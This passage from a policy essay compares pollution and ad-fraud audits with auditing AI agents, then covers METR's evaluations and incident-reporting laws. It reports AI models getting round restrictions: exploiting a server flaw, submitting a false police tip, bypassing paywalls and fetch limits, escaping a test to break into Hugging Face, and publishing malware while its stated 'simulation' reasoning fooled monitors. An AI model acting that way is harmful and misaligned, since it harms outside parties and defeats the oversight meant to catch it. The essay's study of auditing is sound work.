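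The researchers also found that extra government inspections were costly, because officials had to inspect and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up. In Surat, three of them helped test a market in pollution permits that used continuous readings from devices in factory chimneys. Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under ordinary regulation. Such devices reduce the need for auditors to visit, though someone still has to check that the devices work.

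### How far ad verification resembles a pollution audit

The conflict of interest in Gujarat also exists in the market for carbon offsets, where companies that sell credits for reducing emissions choose and pay their auditors. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) cites a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects that had greatly overstated their benefits. Among active auditors approved by the largest offset registry, 64% had validated at least one of these projects. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not that payment caused it, since an auditor that checks hundreds of projects is likely to approve a bad one eventually. Coglianese and Giles blame unconscious bias as well as economic incentives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025). If they are right, a vendor's staff could favour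 a client without intending to.

In advertising, a publisher or exchange that pays for checks on its own traffic is most like a Gujarat factory, because it gains from a clean report. An advertiser usually wants an accurate count, since it pays for ads shown to machines. But its agency or marketing staff, who often choose the vendor, may prefer a low bot count.

The measurements are less alike, because an engineer can take another reading at a chimney ten days later, but nobody can repeat a website visit. It may never become clear whether the visitor was human. A second vendor can examine the same records, but it may make the same mistake if it uses similar signals.

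Auditing standards in Gujarat were also extremely low before the reform, and auditors apparently skipped much of the work. Verification vendors' automated systems do examine the traffic, so the 80% improvement doesn't show how much a similar reform would achieve in advertising.

### Assignment and pooled payment for ad checks

Random assignment would help most where a seller chooses the vendor. An industry body could assign vendors to exchanges and publishers, much as the Media Rating Council picks the accounting firms that audit the vendors. But Gujarat's audits were compulsory, and even there about 30% of plants filed no report in each year of the experiment. An exchange could leave a voluntary scheme, unless large advertisers refused to buy from exchanges that left.

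An advertiser that wants the truth has less to gain from random assignment, which could give it a worse vendor than it would have chosen. If it doesn't trust its agency's choice, it could split its ads randomly between two vendors. In a large campaign, if one vendor found 1% invalid traffic and the other found 4%, the difference would be very unlikely to come from the traffic, though the advertiser still wouldn't know which vendor was wrong.

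Exchanges and publishers could pay for the assigned checks through a small charge on each sale, collected in a fund. The checks would cost about 0.9% of ad spending, based on DoubleVerify's average fee of about 7 cents per thousand ads and the ANA's average price of $8.10 per thousand. The fund would pay the vendor the same amount whatever the vendor found, and no seller could stop the payment.

This would also weaken vendors' reason to improve, because they would keep getting work even if their competitors caught more bots. Pollution auditors can use standard methods for years, but bot detectors have to keep up with new disguises. Pooled payment therefore needs something like the accuracy bonus, which requires a way to measure accuracy.

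### Repeat checks with planted traffic

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor randomly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. They didn't need to do this in Gujarat because engineers could measure the pollution again. In advertising, a tester could do this by planting its own bots among a website's visitors, because it would know that those visitors were bots.

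The test would also need visits by recruited people, to measure each vendor's false positives. It could include AI agents shopping on behalf of real customers, once the industry agrees on how vendors should label them.

With both error rates, the tester could estimate how much of a site's ordinary traffic is invalid:

invalid share = (*t* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*)

where *t* is the share of all visits that the vendor flags, *s* is the share of planted bots it catches and *e* is the share of recruited people it wrongly flags. If a vendor flags 3% of visits, catches 60% of the planted bots and wrongly flags 1% of the people, the estimate is 3.4%. But if real fraudsters' bots are harder to catch and the vendor finds only 30% of them, the true share is 6.9%. The planted bots therefore have to resemble current fraud, and the tester has to keep changing them so that vendors don't learn to recognize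 the test.

Planting traffic is cheaper than sending engineers to factories. If 10,000 test visits each load one ad at the ANA's average price, refunding the advertisers costs $81. Recruiting people would cost more, especially to measure a low error rate, since a vendor that wrongly flags 0.1% of human visits would make only about ten errors in 10,000. The tester would also need income that doesn't depend on the vendors, or the same conflict of interest could arise between tester and vendor. Duflo and colleagues similarly warn that the engineers who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

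More accurate reports would not change much if nobody acted on them. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that could cut off their electricity. But in 2025 Adalytics found that some bots still received ads after a vendor's tool had identified them. Advertisers would create a penalty similar to the regulator's by paying only for views that the vendor counts as valid, provided the seller can't choose or dismiss the vendor.

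## Auditing what AI agents do across the economy

Planted traffic can show how well a vendor recognizes machines, but not whether an AI agent behaved acceptably on a website. An agent might sign every request and still send a false report to the police, or it might pose as Chrome and just buy the shoes its user wanted. A website can sometimes judge behaviour without knowing what the visitor is, as a spam filter does. But to stop bad behaviour from happening again, someone has to trace it to the company that runs the agent.

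### Who earns from an agent's work

Many companies can earn money from a single task, and each sees a different part of it.

| | How it earns money | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | By subscription or per token (a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes) | The instructions, the model's written reasoning and its actions, if the model runs on the developer's servers |
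| Cloud host | By computing time | How much traffic leaves and where it goes, but rarely what it contains |
| Payment network | A fee on each payment | The shop, the amount and the cardholder |
| Marketplace | A commission on each order | The account, the pages opened, the order and any return |
| Ad platform | By the view or click | Page requests and the ads that loaded |
| Any other website | Often nothing | Page requests and submitted forms |

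If an agent orders the wrong shoes, the user or the shop loses money, but both can complain under their contracts, and the card network may reverse the payment. An agent that sends a false tip to the police wastes their time, and no one in the table has to compensate them.

Developers who are paid per token have a small incentive to favor persistent agents. At $10 per million tokens, an agent that gives up after 20,000 tokens brings in 20 cents, while one that uses 200,000 tokens to get around an obstacle brings in $2. On a flat subscription, the extra tokens cost the developer money instead. Either way, *f*, the fee the developer loses by stopping a harmful action, is close to zero. But *r*, what it gains by stopping the action, may also be close to zero if the victims aren't customers.

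### What Claude did on other people's websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports what the company's Claude models did during its own tests and internal work. It describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website,
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee,
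- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in Claude's own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but outsiders can't check this in most cases because it withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request.

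The Philadelphia police described one case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com and filled in a form saying it might have information about an unsolved murder.

*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays reporting that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after its model submitted it through a form. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. That timing puts the discovery after 18 September, so Anthropic took at most 19 days to report the tip, and most of the delay came from not noticing it.

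The police had already marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Police filtering, rather than any action by Anthropic, limited the harm.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company is also changing how it trains Claude, because most of the cases involved what it calls "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Cutting off web access should prevent similar accidents in those tests, but it doesn't protect websites from customers' agents, which need the live web to be useful.

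Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August, describes a classifier that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. This earlier safeguard probably wouldn't have stopped the police tip, because the test that produced the tip used live web pages on purpose.

### What the websites could have noticed

The police could see that the tip was worthless, but they didn't know that an AI model had written it. A CAPTCHA or a confirmation email might have blocked the submission, but either might also have put off a witness who wanted to stay anonymous. Losing a real tip about a murder is much worse than receiving a false one.

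The owner of the server with the software flaw could have found Claude's commands in its logs. But an owner who leaves a basic flaw unfixed may not read the logs closely either. A site that charges for data could compare the requests it answered with its payment records to find anyone, human or machine, who got in without paying.

The link-shortening cases would have been almost impossible to notice from outside. A website would have received an ordinary page request, because the limit Claude avoided was in Anthropic's software. Only Anthropic could have detected all four kinds of action.

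### Logs that ad networks never had

The fundamental problem Tuzhilin described was that software can't detect the intent behind a click. A developer that runs an agent has much more evidence of intent, because it can record what the user asked for, what the model wrote while working and what it did next. Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows how useful these records are and where they fall short.

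In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), this prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs of its own. It found three incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems after a configuration mistake left it connected to the internet.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which the model also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which had not yet begun its outside investigation.

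Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious or worse. A false police tip is much less serious, so the review could have left one out and its finding would still be correct.

The four incidents involved only seven test runs, so a random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of those runs. Accountants can check an ad-measurement company's counts by sampling because invalid traffic is common, but an auditor looking for rare harm has to search nearly every transcript.

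A model's own account of its reasons can also mislead auditors. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public library that supplies most of the code Python programmers download, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this largely at face value, but later decided that the model had ignored strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed this incident because they also accepted the model's reasoning.

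An auditor should therefore also collect complaints from websites and ask the developer for the matching logs. The developer won't have those logs when someone runs a downloadable model on their own computers. In that case, any records belong to whoever operates the agent.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In a separate 2026 assessment, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment shows what terms an AI developer will currently accept from an outside assessor, though it didn't cover what agents do on websites.

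Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took up the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR staff also saw employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

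METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data. METR says other large AI companies have also provided access and tokens, so it depends on the companies it studies for some of its resources, though not for fees.

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

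Readers therefore know METR's conclusion but can't check much of the reasoning. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. METR's conclusion is still more useful than the Media Rating Council's accreditation logo, because readers know what is missing and can tell how far to rely on METR's word.

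Audits of AI agents can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents that the companies use internally. METR says that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic has since expanded METR's role. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in the same article that evaluators' expertise and repeatable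 tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest if the staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as accountants doing an audit.

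METR's record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An assessor that only wanted to please Anthropic wouldn't have published either criticism. But the record doesn't address Gyges's point about authority, because METR can't make Anthropic act on its findings, and it can't stay on if Anthropic asks it to leave.

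METR's investigation of the attacks on real systems comes closer to an audit of agents' behaviour. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the agreement doesn't require it to.

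### When the victim isn't a customer

An advertiser that distrusts an ad network can take its money elsewhere, and that pressure, when it works at all, makes *r* large in advertising. Many of the people an agent might harm can't apply it. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no business with Anthropic that they could withdraw.

AI agents can also do more harm than machine views of ads. An advertiser can lose only what it paid for the view, and much of that money goes to someone else in the chain. An agent that earns its developer 50 cents can delete a stranger's records, a loss with no matching gain for anyone else.

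Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a year, and ten of them each do $20,000 of damage to outsiders. A monitoring system that costs $60,000 would prevent half of this damage, saving outsiders $100,000. If bad publicity costs the company only a tenth of the damage, the system saves the company $10,000 and isn't worth buying for it.

Making the company pay for all the damage would give it enough reason to run the monitor, but only if victims can tell who caused the damage. If they trace one case in five, the monitor saves the company $20,000, which is less than the monitor costs. They would need to trace three in five for it to pay for itself. Liability therefore works better when agents are identifiable and developers keep logs.

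Rare harm is also hard to price. If incidents happen independently and a company has four in a year, its long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten a year. Anthropic's four incidents weren't independent, because the same outside partner had built all the tests. A flaw in a popular model could similarly cause harm through thousands of customers' agents in the same week.

### What the law requires

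California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip in a spam folder would not qualify. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, but they must disclose the extent to which they did. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

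Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act calls for developers to use independent external evaluators in many cases.

Laws on compensation are changing. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that develop or use AI from arguing in court, as a defense, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A revised EU directive on product liability, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injuries and for damage to property or data without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under it, so a police department couldn't.

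The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds a pledge, which Anthropic has signed, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. None of these rules gives the owner of an ordinary website a general right to learn when an agent has misbehaved on it.

Public disclosure doesn't make up for this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, the latest edition, found that developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents it covered. It found no information about outside testing for 23 of them.

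### Who would pay for the check, and who would choose it

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would put the cost and the choice in different hands.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who chooses the checker | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Agent operators and websites | Each website decides whom to trust | A known agent can still misbehave |
| Logs open to auditors | The developer, or donors who support the auditor | Usually the developer | The developer can limit access and publication |
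| Duty to report incidents | The developer | The developer investigates itself | Companies can report only what they notice |
| Liability | Whoever the court holds responsible | The court and each side's experts | Victims have to trace the harm |
| Insurance | The developer or the business that uses the agent | The insurer | Rare, linked losses are hard to price |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a list the government approves | Developers may pick a lenient verifier |

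An identifier would help auditors more if it pointed to a particular session. A signature identifies the company that runs an agent, but not the session. If the agent also sent a random code with each form, a website could quote the code in a complaint. The company could then find the right transcript without revealing the user's name to the site.

California's limit for reporting an incident runs from the day a company discovers it, so a company can avoid reporting by never searching its logs. Anthropic took over two months to notice the police tip, so even if the law had covered it, the 15-day limit would have brought the warning forward by at most four days. Reporting laws therefore also need to require companies to search their logs, perhaps for any form an agent sends to an emergency service or government agency without the user's approval.

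Insurers have better incentives than most auditors, since an insurer that overlooks a danger has to pay the claims. One start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, already combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard. But an insurer has little reason to worry about harm its customer won't have to pay for, such as harm that victims can't trace to the customer.

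California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed licensed private verifiers approved by the attorney general. A developer whose model they had certified could use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for the verifier that grants it most easily. An injured person might lose a case because a verifier made a mistake. Assigning verifiers at random and paying them the same whatever they find, as in Gujarat, would remove much of this danger. The state would still need to test the verifiers, for example by planting misbehaviour in the logs and checking whether they find it.

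### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The cost would be modest for a large developer. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's time, which at an assumed $8,000 a week comes to about $220,000. Having a model review 9.2 million flagged transcripts at an assumed 10 cents each would cost $920,000. A start-up couldn't afford this much, but it would have far fewer transcripts. The law could also base the duties on how many actions a company's agents take.

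Privacy is a more serious objection. Anthropic's 481 million transcripts came from its own tests and training, while customers' sessions may contain addresses, card numbers and questions about their health. An auditor doesn't need to read most customer sessions. The developer could run the search on its own computers under the auditor's supervision and hand over only the flagged passages, with names removed. When a website complains, the auditor might need to open only one session.

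Keeping the logs is a privacy risk, but a developer that deletes them after 30 days can't investigate a complaint that arrives on day 81. Keeping everything for a year would solve that, though it would also give hackers more to steal. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full conversations sooner but keep a short record of what each agent submitted, bought or deleted.

Trade secrets justify some redaction. As Anthropic says, details of how it speeds up its research could help its competitors. But competitors would learn almost nothing about how to train a model from the fact that one sent a form to the police. The information that most needs protecting in these cases often belongs to the website, such as a flaw it hasn't fixed. An auditor could wait until the website fixes the flaw before publishing, as security researchers often do.

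Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that people are discussing auditing before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could verify. Cotra would prefer the evidence to be public, because safety standards can't develop from private judgements.

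This is a strong argument about loss of control, but it applies less to agents' everyday behaviour. Comparing two sets of logs can often establish whether an agent sent a form, paid for the data it took or deleted someone's records. Publishing more evidence would help here too, because auditors still have to agree on which actions are acceptable. Anthropic has released the full transcript of the PyPI incident, so outsiders can test their own monitors on a case that persuaded Anthropic's monitor.
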